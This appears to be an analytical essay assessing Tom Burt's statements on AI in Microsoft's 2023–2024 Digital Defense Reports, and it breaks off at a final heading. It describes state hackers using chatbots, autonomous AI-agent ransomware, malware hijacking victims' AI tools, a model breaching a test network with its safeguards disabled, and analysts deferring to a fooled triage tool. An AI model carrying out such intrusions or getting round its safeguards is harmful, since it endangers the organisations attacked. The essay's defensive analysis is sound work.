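# Tom Burt on AI in Microsoft's Digital Defense Reports of 2023 and 2024

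## Who Tom Burt is and what the two reports are

Tom Burt is an American lawyer who ran Customer Security and Trust, the Microsoft division that works against hackers and foreign propaganda and speaks for the company on cybersecurity policy. In October 2023 and October 2024 he signed the introductions to the Microsoft Digital Defense Report, the company's yearly public account of cyber threats and defences. In those introductions and related blog posts and interviews, he made three claims relevant to artificial intelligence (AI): that governments and criminals were starting to use AI in their attacks, that it would eventually help defenders more than attackers, and that rules for how states behave online fail because governments face no consequences for breaking them.

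Tom Burt was a litigator before he worked in security. According to *Tom Burt*, a 2019 biography in the U.S. House of Representatives' files, he studied human biology at Stanford and law at the University of Washington, then became a litigation partner at a Seattle firm, where he worked on intellectual property, environmental and voting rights cases. He joined Microsoft in 1995 and led its litigation group from 1996 to 2007.

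His division also did much of its work through the courts. It included the Digital Crimes Unit, according to the World Economic Forum's *Tom Burt*. The unit sues to seize the servers and internet domains that hackers depend on. Burt announced several such operations on Microsoft's blog in 2019 and 2020, including a case against criminals exploiting the COVID-19 pandemic. Fast Company Middle East's *How Microsoft VP Tom Burt protects individuals and governments from cyberattacks* profiled him for using the legal system against a Russian-backed attack on Ukraine. Such attacks come from nation-state actors, the industry's term for hacking or propaganda groups that work for or on behalf of a government.

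Burt described his other responsibilities in October 2023 on Microsoft's podcast *Public Sector Future*. One of his teams, the Microsoft Threat Analysis Center, investigated influence operations, in which a state tries to change what people abroad believe or do, often covertly. Other teams lobbied governments on cybersecurity rules, handled national security matters and built software for the division. He also sat on an advisory council on AI and the US elections, according to Aspen Digital's *Tom Burt*.

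Burt still held the post on 15 October 2024, when he summarised that year's report in Microsoft's *Escalating Cyber Threats Demand Stronger Global Defense and Cooperation* (2024). By 23 April 2025 Microsoft was listing Amy Hogan-Burney, a former FBI and Justice Department lawyer, as vice president for Customer Security and Trust, so the handover happened in those six months. Hogan-Burney and Igor Tsyganskiy, Microsoft's chief information security officer, signed the introduction to the next edition, Microsoft (2025). Nothing Burt signed for the report therefore draws on a full year of data ending after June 2024.

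### What the reports cover and where the numbers come from

Each report covers one Microsoft financial year. The October 2023 report, the fourth in the series, covers July 2022 through June 2023, and the October 2024 report covers the following twelve months. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so the public had easy access to a capable chatbot for only the last seven months of the 2023 report's period. Chatbots are the most familiar form of generative AI, which produces text, images, audio, video or code on request.

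Burt's contribution to the reports is short. The 2023 edition has 131 pages, according to Industrial Cyber's *New Microsoft Digital Defense Report calls upon critical infrastructure sector to focus*, and his introduction fills two of them. Analysts and engineers from many Microsoft teams supplied the chapters on cybercrime, nation-state threats, infrastructure, new defences and cooperation. Statistics from those chapters come from Microsoft and can be attributed to Burt only where he repeats them.

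The reports draw on what Microsoft calls signals, the records of activity that it collects from devices, accounts, email and cloud services. Most signals are innocent, and one can be as minor as a successful sign-in. Microsoft looks for the few that point to an attack. In its executive summary, Microsoft (2023) reported 65 trillion signals a day, from sources that included 135 million managed devices. It said that automated analysis did the first sorting, supported by more than 10,000 security staff. The 2024 edition raised the daily figure to 78 trillion. More recently, on the FBI's *Ahead of the Threat* podcast, Brett Leatherman of the bureau's cyber division put it at over 100 trillion.

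That growth complicates comparisons between years. Microsoft may see more attacks because attackers are busier, or because it has more customers and logs more of what they do, and it's impossible to tell which from the total alone. Changes in the pattern of attacks are easier to trust. For example, Microsoft found that Iranian hackers shifted markedly towards targets in Israel after the Israel-Hamas war broke out in October 2023, and a gradual rise in the number of customers would not by itself produce that shift.

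The blind spots are harder to judge from outside, though Microsoft's own findings reveal some of them. The company knows much less about organisations that use other suppliers than about its customers, and even among its customers it sees best the machines enrolled in its security tools. Yet the 2023 edition found that 80 to 90 percent of successful ransomware break-ins (ransomware locks up a victim's files until the victim pays) began on unmanaged devices. Skilled intruders are also the most likely to escape notice. Burt said on the podcast that Chinese groups in particular had taken to "living off the land", which means using the commands already present in a network instead of installing malicious code, and that this made them very hard to find.

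A log can record that a deceptive email arrived and that someone clicked on it, but not whether a person or a language model wrote the email. Analysts have to infer that from the wording, files the attackers leave behind or an AI provider's records. The 65 trillion signals are therefore weaker evidence for a claim about attackers' use of AI than for a count of password attacks.

Microsoft does not publish the underlying data, so outsiders cannot check its counts. It also sells security products, and the advice in the reports often leads readers to them. Burt's 2023 introduction urges a faster move of critical computing to the cloud, and Microsoft is one of the largest cloud suppliers. On the podcast he promoted Security Copilot, a forthcoming Microsoft AI assistant for security staff, and mentioned that governments and firms could subscribe to his own team's analyses of foreign propaganda.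 These interests do not make the figures false, and some of the advice earns Microsoft little. Burt pressed hardest for multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity on top of the password and which any competitor can supply. But Microsoft chooses what to count and which counts to publish, and it has a stake in how alarming they look.

In The CyberWire's *How Microsoft Is Redefining Global Cyber Defense* (2025), Hogan-Burney said she wanted people to use the report's sixth edition as a checklist, and hoped the data would look different a year later because readers had followed it. Burt had described his edition similarly, as a complete picture of what Microsoft's teams were seeing, with advice on what to do about it.

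### The texts in which Burt speaks

Burt's views on AI in this period come from seven texts. Microsoft published all of them, the interviews included, and the questions are friendly.

The earliest is an interview from June 2023, which Microsoft released as an edited transcript after he had attended a defence conference in Singapore. Three more are from October 2023. They are the signed introduction, the podcast, and a blog summary titled "Espionage fuels global cyberattacks", which Microsoft lists under his name on 5 October. Late that year he recorded a video conversation for the company's European policy series. Microsoft's *AI and the future of cybersecurity* (2024) mostly paraphrases the conversation. The page is dated February 2024, but Burt is clearly looking ahead to that year. The last two are the signed introduction and the blog summary from October 2024.

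Burt writes little about AI in the formal texts. Roughly 100 of the 2023 introduction's 640 or so words concern it, in one five-sentence paragraph and a closing clause. He expects attackers to use AI for, among other things, better phishing (deceptive messages meant to make someone give up a password, open a harmful file or send money), and expects defenders to benefit in the longer run. The rest of the introduction covers Russian malware in Ukraine, Iranian pressure on Albania, Chinese espionage, organised cybercrime and the faults of new reporting rules. The proportion is similar in his October 2024 blog summary, which has seven sentences on AI in more than a thousand words, placed between online fraud and the case for deterrence.

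Burt explains his reasoning in the podcast, where a single answer about AI lasts around seven of the 41 minutes, but two of the figures he gives there are imprecise. He said Microsoft tracked over 300 nation-state groups, while the report's figure is 300 threat actors of every kind, 160 of them working for states. He also said multifactor authentication could protect against more than 98 percent of all attacks in the past year. The published finding is that it cuts the risk of compromise by 99.2 percent, which applies to account break-ins but not, for example, to attacks that flood a website with traffic. Neither error changes his argument, but the printed version is more reliable where the two differ.

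### Reading one number: 600 million attacks a day

The most widely repeated figure from Burt's two years is in print, and it needs just as much care. Burt opens his October 2024 summary by saying that Microsoft customers face more than 600 million attacks a day by criminals and states, "ranging from ransomware to phishing to identity attacks". An identity attack is an attempt to get into an account by posing as its owner. Most readers will take Burt's sentence to mean that the 600 million attacks are a broad mixture of crimes.

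The arithmetic suggests that the headline figure of 600 million attacks a day counts almost only password attacks. Microsoft also reported blocking 7,000 password attacks a second over the year, which comes to 604.8 million a day. The trade press read the figure that way at the time. ITPro's *Microsoft logs 600 million identity attacks per day as threat actors collaborate* treated the whole number as identity attacks and said more than 99 percent of them were password attacks. On that reading, at most six million a day are anything else, and the total doesn't include ransomware.

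Other kinds of attack are far rarer. In its October 2023 summary, Microsoft reported 619,000 attempts in a year to knock a service offline with a flood of traffic, or about 1,700 a day. It also counted about 6,000 attempts a day to wear users down with repeated sign-in prompts until they approved one. Adding these numbers to 600 million would barely change the total.

The figure therefore mostly measures automated guessing. An attacker's program tries common or stolen passwords against long lists of accounts, and Microsoft's systems reject them. Each try costs the attacker almost nothing. If each guess counts as an attack, as a rate of thousands a second implies, one person with one program can account for millions of attacks. The total does not show how many attackers there were, how many accounts they got into or how much damage they did. Burt mentioned both criminals and states but did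 not divide the total between them.

The number of attempted attacks can rise while the harm falls. In the same 2024 summary, Burt reported that ransomware attacks had risen 2.75-fold in a year, while the number that encrypted the victim's files had fallen threefold.

The figure is also a poor measure of growth, because Microsoft gave three different counts of much the same thing for the previous year. One was 4,000 password attacks a second, or about 346 million a day, which would make the 2024 rate of 7,000 a second a rise of 75 percent. The other two are in the 2023 summary. Microsoft said there that it had thwarted 237 billion brute-force password attempts over the year, or roughly 650 million a day, which would mean that attacks stayed about level in 2024. It also said that password attacks on its cloud accounts had jumped early in 2023 from 3 billion to over 30 billion a month, or a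 billion a day, which would mean a fall of 40 percent by 2024. The counts probably differ in which products and months they include.

Guessing on this scale works only because many accounts are protected by nothing but a password. In 2024, just 41 percent of Microsoft's enterprise customers used multifactor authentication. The scale of the guessing is worth very little as evidence about AI, because password guessing is older than generative AI and doesn't require it. On the FBI's podcast, Leatherman said that 97 percent of identity attacks are plain guessing and called them the least sophisticated type.

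## How attackers were using AI, according to Burt

In June 2023 an interviewer for Microsoft asked Burt whether AI was making attacks more sophisticated. "Not yet," he replied. But he said that Russian and Chinese propagandists had begun using AI tools to improve their videos, images and text, and that there were reports of criminals using large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, to write more persuasive phishing messages. His "not yet" therefore applied only to the break-ins themselves, which worked as they had before.

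Two texts by Burt from October 2023 differ on whether attackers were already using AI, mostly because they list different uses. In the introduction he signed for Microsoft (2023), Burt put attackers' use of AI in the future: "We will undoubtedly see" them refine phishing messages and develop malware with it. His blog summary for Microsoft said attackers were "already using AI as a weapon" to polish phishing messages and produce synthetic images for influence operations, though "weapon" is a strong word for polishing messages. Malware appears only in the introduction's forecast, and synthetic images only in the blog summary. Phishing appears in both, but the introduction's forecast was out of date, since Burt had mentioned it in June as something criminals were reportedly already using AI for.

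Burt's most precise statement, and the best one to hold him to, came on Microsoft's podcast that month, where he separated what Microsoft had observed from what people feared. The host, Alvaro Vitta, suggested that criminals had built their own chatbots without safeguards and were already selling them and using them against organisations around the world. Burt didn't take this up, and said the first task was to understand the true scope of the threat. He said attackers mainly used generative AI to refine phishing, and the other use he had seen was fake imagery in state propaganda. People worried that AI programming tools would help attackers write malware faster, but Microsoft was "not really seeing evidence of that to any significant extent so far".

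In October 2024, a year after calling AI a weapon, Burt used milder language. He wrote for Microsoft that criminals and states had started "experimenting with AI" the year before and were learning how its efficiencies could help them target victims. He did not suggest that attackers had cut back on AI in the meantime.

### Phishing

Burt explained on the podcast that fluent text matters because a careful reader can often spot a fraudulent message by language that is a little awkward or doesn't sound like a native speaker's. Such language is common with criminals and happens sometimes with state hackers, many of whom write in a language that isn't their own. A language model fixes the awkward wording in seconds, so the reader loses a test that required no software and almost no training.

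A well-written malicious email may still have other warning signs, such as the wrong sender's address, a link to an unfamiliar site, or a strange request for a password or an urgent payment. In *Navigating cyberthreats and strengthening defenses in the era of AI*, from February 2024, Microsoft described an influx of perfectly written malicious emails and said it was working on ways to detect them from signals other than how they were written. It did not say how many there were.

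Burt gave no figure for how much AI helps phishers. The clearest way to measure this is to send similar people messages written with and without AI and compare how many click. Microsoft's incident data can't replace such an experiment, but the latest figures are consistent with what he described. Attackers got in through phishing in 7 percent of the incidents Microsoft recorded in its 2025 reporting year and 23 percent in 2026, according to *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes* (Coker, 2026). Coker thought generative AI was likely part of the reason, since it lets attackers personalise convincing messages in bulk.

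Some of that jump in phishing may reflect a change in tactics, or in how analysts label them. Over the same period, the share of incidents that Microsoft attributed to social engineering, or tricking people, fell from 15 to 7 percent. Phishing is normally a kind of social engineering, but 23 percent can't be part of 7 percent, so Microsoft must count the two separately. Together they rose from 22 to 30 percent, half the increase for phishing alone. These figures are also shares of a total, so phishing's share would rise if other kinds of break-in became rarer, even if the number of phishing incidents stayed the same.

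The timing also suggests that large-scale personalisation, which takes more than correcting sentences, explains the rise in phishing's success better than good grammar does. Chatbots that write fluent English had been public for more than a year and a half when the 2025 reporting year began in July 2024, yet phishing still accounted for only 7 percent of incidents that year. If good grammar were enough to make phishing much more successful, the rise should have come sooner.

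Burt also left out AI voice imitation. Microsoft warned in February 2024 that three seconds of recorded speech, for example from a voicemail greeting, could be enough to train a model to imitate someone. In his October 2024 summary, Burt listed voice phishing among the usual ways attackers get into a ransomware victim's network, but he didn't connect it with AI.

### Influence operations

Burt was most pessimistic about propaganda. On the podcast he predicted that authoritarian governments would have an "asymmetric advantage" in it, meaning a benefit from AI that the other side can't match. He argued that principles of free speech and democracy restrain most Western governments, at least to some extent, but not authoritarian ones, so the advantage doesn't depend on having better AI. Without that restraint, Russia and China have spent heavily on networks of people, online outlets and traditional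 media on every continent. AI gives those networks better material to distribute. Burt called them "very effective" and "way ahead of the West", and found it very hard to say how democracies could respond.

The networks Burt had in mind were largely in place before generative AI. In the October 2023 blog he described a Chinese operation with coordinated accounts on dozens of platforms and hundreds of lifestyle influencers posting in many languages. Iran's destructive cyberattacks on the Albanian government in July and September 2022, which it followed with a propaganda campaign, came before the release of ChatGPT. So if authoritarian states do have an advantage, most of it comes from their means of distribution and their willingness to use them, while AI makes the content easier to produce.

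In October 2024, Burt reported that groups affiliated with China favoured AI-generated images, while groups affiliated with Russia concentrated on audio across different media. A chart accompanying his summary rated how much China, Russia, and Iran with its proxies used AI for text, images, and audio or video. He wrote, "So far, we have not observed this content being effective in swaying audiences."

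The 2024 finding is consistent with what he said in 2023 if the networks were effective and the AI material added little to them. It would then undercut his fear about AI in particular, but not his worry about Russian and Chinese media networks. But he never gave a measurement for the networks either. The one success he described on the podcast was Iran's pressure on Albania, which he thought had worked when the Albanian authorities moved against an Iranian dissident group there. He told that story as an example of destructive hacking, and persuasion played no part in it.

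Burt published the 2024 finding three weeks before the US presidential election, and in the same text he expected Iranian and Russian activity to accelerate before the vote. Microsoft can trace accounts and measure how far a fake image spreads much more easily than it can tell whether anyone changed their mind. Finding that out takes surveys or experiments, and he cited none. His sentence is good evidence that no AI fake had caused an obvious upset by mid-October 2024, but much weaker evidence about small shifts in opinion or the last weeks of the campaign.

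Microsoft's emphasis has since changed. In its list of takeaways from the latest edition, Microsoft (2026) warned that synthetic content erodes confidence in digital communication generally. As real and fake become harder to tell apart, people may become easier to manipulate and less willing to believe genuine sources. Burt asked whether a particular fake swayed its audience, which would miss that kind of damage.

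### Reconnaissance and research on targets

In October 2024, near his remarks on AI, Burt wrote that Microsoft had seen a surge in election-related homoglyph domains, which are web addresses built from look-alike characters, such as a zero in place of the letter "o". The company was monitoring more than 10,000 of them. Burt believed that some belonged to criminals after money and others to state groups doing reconnaissance (gathering information about a target before an attack) for political ends. He didn't claim that the attackers had used AI, and registering such an address doesn't require it.

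The evidence that state hackers research their targets with AI comes from other Microsoft staff and from OpenAI. In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI disclosed that five groups working for governments had been using large language models. Microsoft gives such groups two-word names, the second of which indicates the country.

| Group | Country | What it used language models for |
|---|---|---|
| Emerald Sleet | North Korea | Finding think tanks and experts on North Korea; drafting text, probably for targeted phishing; understanding publicly known software flaws; technical troubleshooting |
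| Crimson Sandstorm | Iran | Help with deceiving people; fixing errors and writing software; asking how an intruder might avoid detection on a compromised machine |
| Charcoal Typhoon | China | Learning about particular technologies, platforms and software flaws, apparently as early preparation |
| Salmon Typhoon | China | Testing, throughout 2023, how well the models supplied information on sensitive topics, prominent people, regional politics and US influence |
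| Forest Blizzard | Russia | Researching satellite communication protocols and radar imaging technology; help with writing scripts, or short programs |

Most of these uses are similar to an office worker's everyday use of a chatbot. The companies acted against the accounts involved, but found no significant attacks that used the models they monitored closely. Microsoft suggested that Salmon Typhoon might be in "an experimental phase", and eight months later Burt used the same word to describe attackers in general.

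The disclosure is stronger evidence than most of what Microsoft publishes about attackers' AI use, because it is based on activity inside the AI services. But the two companies could only watch certain models, so they would have missed a group that ran an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and use without the developer's supervision) on its own computers.

It also shows that Burt's account in October 2023 was incomplete. He told the podcast that Microsoft saw "actual deployment of AI by the bad guys" in phishing and fake imagery. He left out research on targets, which state spies seem to have found most useful. Salmon Typhoon was querying language models throughout that year. Burt may well have faithfully reported what Microsoft's signals showed him, since a hacker reading up on a target leaves no trace on the target's network. The Iranian group's requests for coding help and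 advice on evasion also came close to the malware development that he had set aside.

### What attackers have done since

Burt's judgement about malware was the first to go out of date. Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025), which summarises the Digital Defense Report covering July 2024 to June 2025, reports that criminals were using AI to speed up malware development and make more realistic synthetic content. Microsoft presented this as adding to an older trend, in which automation and ready-made tools let people with little technical skill run larger operations. It did not quantify AI's share.

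In a statement in Help Net Security's *What Microsoft's 2025 report reveals about the new rules of engagement*, Burt's successor Amy Hogan-Burney and Igor Tsyganskiy listed uses that Burt had not mentioned, including finding software vulnerabilities and automating lateral movement, which is an intruder's spread from the first compromised machine to others on the network. They added that autonomous malware and AI agents were "now capable of adapting their tactics on the fly". An agent here is an AI system that carries out a series of steps on its own and adjusts to what it finds.

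The chronology in the next edition makes that last remark seem premature, at least as a description of real attacks. Microsoft (2026), a Microsoft employee's summary of the chronology, lists three stages. Between September and November 2025, AI helped to orchestrate an espionage campaign, which was disclosed by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Between April and June 2026, models completed whole attacks in laboratory networks. In July 2026, increasingly complex autonomous attacks on real victims appeared.

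The best-known of the July attacks is JadePuffer, a ransomware operation that the security company Sysdig identified and named. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says*, presented it as the first such attack that an AI agent had planned and executed entirely without human direction. N2K CyberWire's *JADEPUFFER* (2026), the notes to a Microsoft podcast with two Sysdig researchers, more cautiously calls it "one of the first documented cases" and refers to the direction of a threat actor, which suggests that a person directed the agent. Both descriptions could be accurate if a criminal chose the aim and left the individual steps to the agent.

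Microsoft has since seen other AI-orchestrated intrusions that share elements with JadePuffer. The attackers got in through internet-facing services running software with known flaws, so the new element was AI's role in carrying out the intrusions. Such intrusions remain few, and people still meaningfully direct most of the complex intrusions that Microsoft has observed from start to finish. Microsoft's caveat deserves some weight because the company sells defences against AI-run attacks and has little reason to play down how common they are.

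AI has made attacks faster more widely than it has made them autonomous. Coker reports that attackers with AI can find passwords, spread through a network and remove data in minutes, which used to take days. Microsoft's *2026 Digital Defense Report* (2026), an online summary by two of the company's security executives, describes parts of the attack as shrinking "from days to seconds". The opening statement of the full edition, Microsoft (2026), also uses minutes, which is the safer reading.

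Attackers have also become faster at exploiting software flaws. Break-ins through applications exposed to the internet rose from 15 to 24 percent of incidents between the 2025 and 2026 reporting years, and Coker linked the rise to AI tools that search for vulnerabilities. Attackers can also compare software before and after an update to find the flaw it fixed, then attack those who haven't installed the update. AI makes this comparison faster and more reliable. Microsoft now puts the median time from the discovery of a flaw in the wild to a working attack at under 24 hours.

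Some attackers use AI that their victims already have, whereas Burt discussed AI as something attackers would acquire. Malware called "s1ngularity" took over AI command-line tools that victims had installed and used them to search for passwords and other secrets. It leaked about 2,000 secrets and 20,000 files from 225 victims.

### How well Burt dated the trend

Burt was mostly right about what was happening at the time, and he was right to resist the podcast host's more dramatic version. The evidence in October 2023 did not yet support announcing a wave of AI-written malware. His forecast in the signed introduction that such a wave would come has also held up.

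Burt judged the pace of change less well. In October 2024, "experimenting" was a fair description of what state groups were doing with chatbots, but it was already too weak for phishing, where he had described actual deployment a year earlier. Anthropic disclosed its espionage case thirteen months after October 2024, and JadePuffer followed eight months later. In the statements above, Burt never raised the possibility that AI would carry out an intrusion itself or find the flaws that let intruders in. The February 2024 disclosure contained a small hint of the second, since the North Korean group and one of the Chinese groups had been asking language models about software vulnerabilities.

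It would be harsh to blame Burt for missing a change that came so quickly, and Microsoft still maintains that AI has added only speed and scale to attacks, not new methods. But anyone relying on his account of AI in October 2024 would have learned to distrust well-written emails and found nothing about installing updates faster.

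## Burt's case that AI will favour defenders

Burt expected defenders to gain more from AI than attackers in the "intermediate to longer term", with propaganda the only exception. He gave his full reasoning only once, on the October 2023 podcast for Microsoft. His argument depends on what it takes to build AI for security and who can afford it.

### Experts, computing and data

Burt said that using AI in cybersecurity requires expert staff and a great deal of money and data. Specialists in machine learning and data science are scarce, and the main cloud companies employ many of them. Microsoft had to build a supercomputer so that OpenAI could train the models behind ChatGPT, and was building more for itself. Each question a user types also takes processing power in a data centre. Burt put the total cost in the billions of dollars, which few companies or governments can afford.

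Burt thought data was the defenders' biggest advantage. Microsoft can train algorithms on its 65 trillion daily signals to detect unusual activity. The system can then block a suspicious program, or warn the customer and let them decide. Attackers can't see those signals, so Burt concluded that they could never match the defenders' "asymmetric advantage".

That conclusion holds for anyone who wants to build a detector like Microsoft's, which has to find a few intruders among trillions of innocent events. But an attacker needs only one way in, and may not need much data to find it.

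### The example of Ukraine

Burt's evidence that AI defence already worked came from the war in Ukraine. In June 2023 he told an interviewer for Microsoft that the company's Defender for Endpoint software had used an AI algorithm to recognise Russian wiper malware, which destroys a victim's data, and had stopped it from installing itself in a customer's network. In his signed introduction to Microsoft (2023), he wrote that the first successful use of AI to help defend against Russian cyberattacks was in Ukraine.

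Burt gave the product, the type of malware and the outcome, but not the customer, the date or the malware's name. He didn't say how many attacks the algorithm had stopped or missed. It is also unclear whether older antivirus methods, which look for code that analysts have already identified, would have caught the same program. Without that comparison, the example shows that AI can stop a wiper, but not how much protection it adds to those older methods.

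Burt himself gave other reasons for Ukraine's resilience. Microsoft worked with Ukrainian officials throughout, and its analysts sometimes warned of an attack early enough to prevent it. Ukraine had also changed its laws shortly before the war to let the government move its computing to the cloud, and one of Russia's first missiles targeted the government's data centre. Moving data out of that building protects it from missiles with or without AI.

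The Ukrainian example also involves a different kind of AI from the one that worried people in 2023. Burt described software that recognises harmful code. He did not mention language models, which had newly become available to attackers.

### When the advantage would arrive

Burt gave different dates for the turn in defenders' favour. In his signed introduction of October 2023, he wrote that AI-powered defence "will help reverse the tide" of attacks in the coming years. In his blog summary for Microsoft that month, he wrote that it was "already" doing so, citing Ukraine as an example. Success in Ukraine might count as a beginning, but someone who read only the blog post would think the overall trend had turned. In the same post, he reported that ransomware attacks run by hand rather than automatically had risen by 200 percent since September 2022.

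Late that year, in the video conversation for Microsoft, Burt said he hoped people would look back on 2024 as a transition "from losing these battles to winning these battles". He was counting on regulation and partnerships as well as AI. But he was conceding that defenders were losing, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the tide had already begun to turn.

By October 2024 he was more cautious. In his summary for Microsoft, he called the story of AI and cybersecurity "potentially optimistic" and said AI was still in its early days. He implied that attackers still had the advantage, and that ending it would take commitment from governments and companies. The benefit he could already report was modest. AI helped security staff get through alerts and malicious files in a fraction of the time. That same month Richard Horne, the new head of the NCSC, Britain's cyber security agency,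 was also gloomy about the present, warning of a widening gap between the threats and the collective ability to defend against them.

Burt never said what would show that AI had shifted the advantage to defenders. Without a measure, such as the number of successful break-ins or the cost of ransomware to victims, no one could prove his prediction wrong at any date.

### Attackers don't have to build their own AI

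In June 2023 Burt agreed with his interviewer that so few attackers were using AI because it was expensive. They would need engineers, specialised chips and supercomputer data centres. He added that Microsoft and others must keep such computing resources away from "the bad actors".

Those are the costs of training a model, and an attacker doesn't have to pay them. A developer trains the model once, and each user then pays only for use. The five government groups that Microsoft and OpenAI caught in February 2024 were using existing models through OpenAI's services. Some attackers avoid paying even for use by stealing AI computing capacity, which Microsoft now lists among the attacks on its customers.

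Others can run an open-weight model on their own computers, and the best of these models are not far behind the best closed ones. According to *Open-weight models*, from the research group Epoch AI, the best open-weight model at hacking in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, had found a gap of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two groups tested different models in different ways, so the figures don't show that the gap has since widened.

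Money is no longer much of an obstacle either, though in 2023 Burt was thinking in billions of dollars. Open-weight models are much cheaper to run than closed ones, as The Decoder reported, and their safeguards are easy to bypass. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that the developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model used them to produce working attacks on six releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Each attack needed only one click from the victim.

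Burt's cost barrier now amounts to a delay of around half a year between the best closed models and the ones anyone can download. Defenders can use that time to find and fix their own weaknesses first. In June 2026, the security agencies of the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint warning. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, inferred from it that the agencies no longer expect to confine the most dangerous abilities to responsible users, and that they think defenders have to be quick.

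Burt's point about experts fails for the same reason as his point about money, because whoever downloads a model gets the work of the people who built it. His point about data is stronger. Nobody can download Microsoft's signals, and they remain useful for catching intruders in the act. They are much less useful for finding software flaws, where attackers need only the software itself, which they can often buy.

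The data also helps some defenders far more than others. Microsoft reported in the 2023 edition that 70 percent of the organisations that encountered human-operated ransomware had fewer than 500 employees. It also described a "cyber poverty line", the minimum resources an organisation needs to protect itself. A small charity below that line benefits from Microsoft's detectors only if it can afford them and has someone to respond to the warnings.

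### Trials of Security Copilot

Burt's other example, in 2023, was the upcoming Security Copilot. It lets incident responders, who investigate and contain attacks, ask questions in plain English, and it gathers the answers from several security tools. Burt thought it would ease the shortage of security staff by letting people with less expertise do the work. He also cited an estimate by Microsoft's security team that it would cut some response times from days to hours.

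Microsoft's own researchers then tested the assistant, and their experiments are better evidence than anything Burt cited. *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024) describes a first trial in which participants used a test version of Microsoft's security software, half of them with Copilot. They had to summarise an incident, analyse a script, write a report and decide how to respond. The participants were 149 novices hired through the freelancing site Upwork, according to a summary by Microsoft (2024). Those with Copilot were 44 percent more accurate on multiple-choice questions and, at equal accuracy, 26 percent faster. They thought Copilot had saved them 38 minutes, but judging by the experiment, it saved them about five.

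Experienced staff gained less than people with the least experience, which supports Burt's argument about staffing. Microsoft's *Speed, Accuracy and Sentiment* describes a follow-up with 147 security professionals, in which Copilot users were 12 percent more accurate at analysing scripts. The Futurum Group's *Microsoft Copilot for Security Increases the Efficacy of Security* reports that they were 7 percent more accurate and 22 percent faster across all tasks.

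The assistant also helped with more routine work. Bono and Xu (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, gave 181 freelancers problems such as finding out why an employee couldn't sign in. Copilot users averaged 7.0 points out of 11, about 35 percent more than the control group's 5.2, and took about 30 percent less time. They still missed over a third of the points. Most of the improvement came in written answers, where they had to combine facts from several places. The control group could use other AI tools, and a quarter of them did, which made the comparison fairly tough.

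Laboratory tasks may not resemble a working day, so *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) examined real incidents at 89 organisations that adopted Copilot and 88 similar ones that didn't. By the third month, adopters were resolving incidents 30 percent faster relative to the comparison group. The first two months showed no clear difference, and the third-month result was only just statistically significant by the usual test. The researchers warned that they couldn't establish the cause. For instance, an organisation might have bought Copilot because its security budget had grown, and the same money could have paid for more analysts.

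The largest gain came from a newer tool that sorts suspicious emails reported by employees. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested it with 167 analysts, who each judged 25 emails. With the tool, they found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute of work. That figure assumes the tool makes no mistakes, based on a small sample of 93 emails in which it made none. Under less favourable assumptions about its accuracy and the number of malicious emails, the gain was about threefold. Most of the gain came from letting analysts skip the emails the tool had marked as harmless.

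If analysts skip those emails, an attacker who can fool the tool may never face a human reader. To test what happens when the tool is wrong, Bono deliberately labelled some malicious emails harmless. Analysts who saw that verdict missed 46 percent of them, against 17 percent for analysts working without the tool. Bono took this as a reason not to have people recheck the emails, since they mostly agree with the tool. Overall, though, he found no significant rise in missed threats, even when he assumed a less accurate tool.

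Microsoft ran all these studies on its own products, though it did publish some awkward results. The studies measure how quickly and accurately defenders do particular tasks. They don't show whether fewer attacks succeed, or whether defenders gain more than attackers, which was Burt's claim. A gain of a quarter or a third is valuable, but it looks small beside the reports of attackers finishing in minutes what used to take days. The trials couldn't have found a gain as large as Burt's "days to hours" because the tasks were too short. Bono and Xu told their participants to expect about two hours of work.

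### The balance in 2026

The strongest evidence for the attackers' side is a laboratory test from December 2026. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Designers of earlier tests of this kind often planted a way in, but Zero Energy's designers planted none, so the models had to find their own route. Specialists had also reviewed the network's design for security.

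OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) put the fastest run at 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. Progress has been quick. Earlier in the year, according to Microsoft, two older models completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company with no defenders. One of them, GPT-5.5, also solved a network test, set by the institute, that would take a person an estimated 20 hours.

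The institute had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, so a member of the public couldn't easily repeat the test. A setup error also gave the model a head start. The most important limit for Burt's argument is that no security team was watching, because his whole case rests on software that spots unusual activity and stops it. Zero Energy shows that careful design alone won't keep out the best models, but it doesn't show how they would fare against the kind of monitoring he had in mind. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's cyber agency told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

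Defenders can run the same models against their own networks and programs, and many do. But Microsoft says flaws are increasingly being found faster than they are fixed. Attackers also exploit flaws without waiting for the fixes. Between November 2025 and May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, added more than 110 flaws to its list of those already exploited by attackers, most of them within a week of disclosure.

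Microsoft's 2026 edition predicts that this will last. It forecasts that the number of known but unpatched flaws will rise sharply for several years before it declines. It also estimates that 2026 will bring a record 72,000 newly catalogued flaws.

A fix helps only once people install it. Burt raised this problem on the podcast in 2023, though he didn't connect it to AI. He said it was hard to get more than about 30 percent of users to install an update, even for really important flaws.

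With a timescale of several years from 2026, the forecast fits Burt's long-term view better than his short-term hope for 2024. If developers use AI to check code before releasing it, they should leave fewer flaws for attackers to find, and the backlog could shrink.

### Microsoft's interest, and its own security

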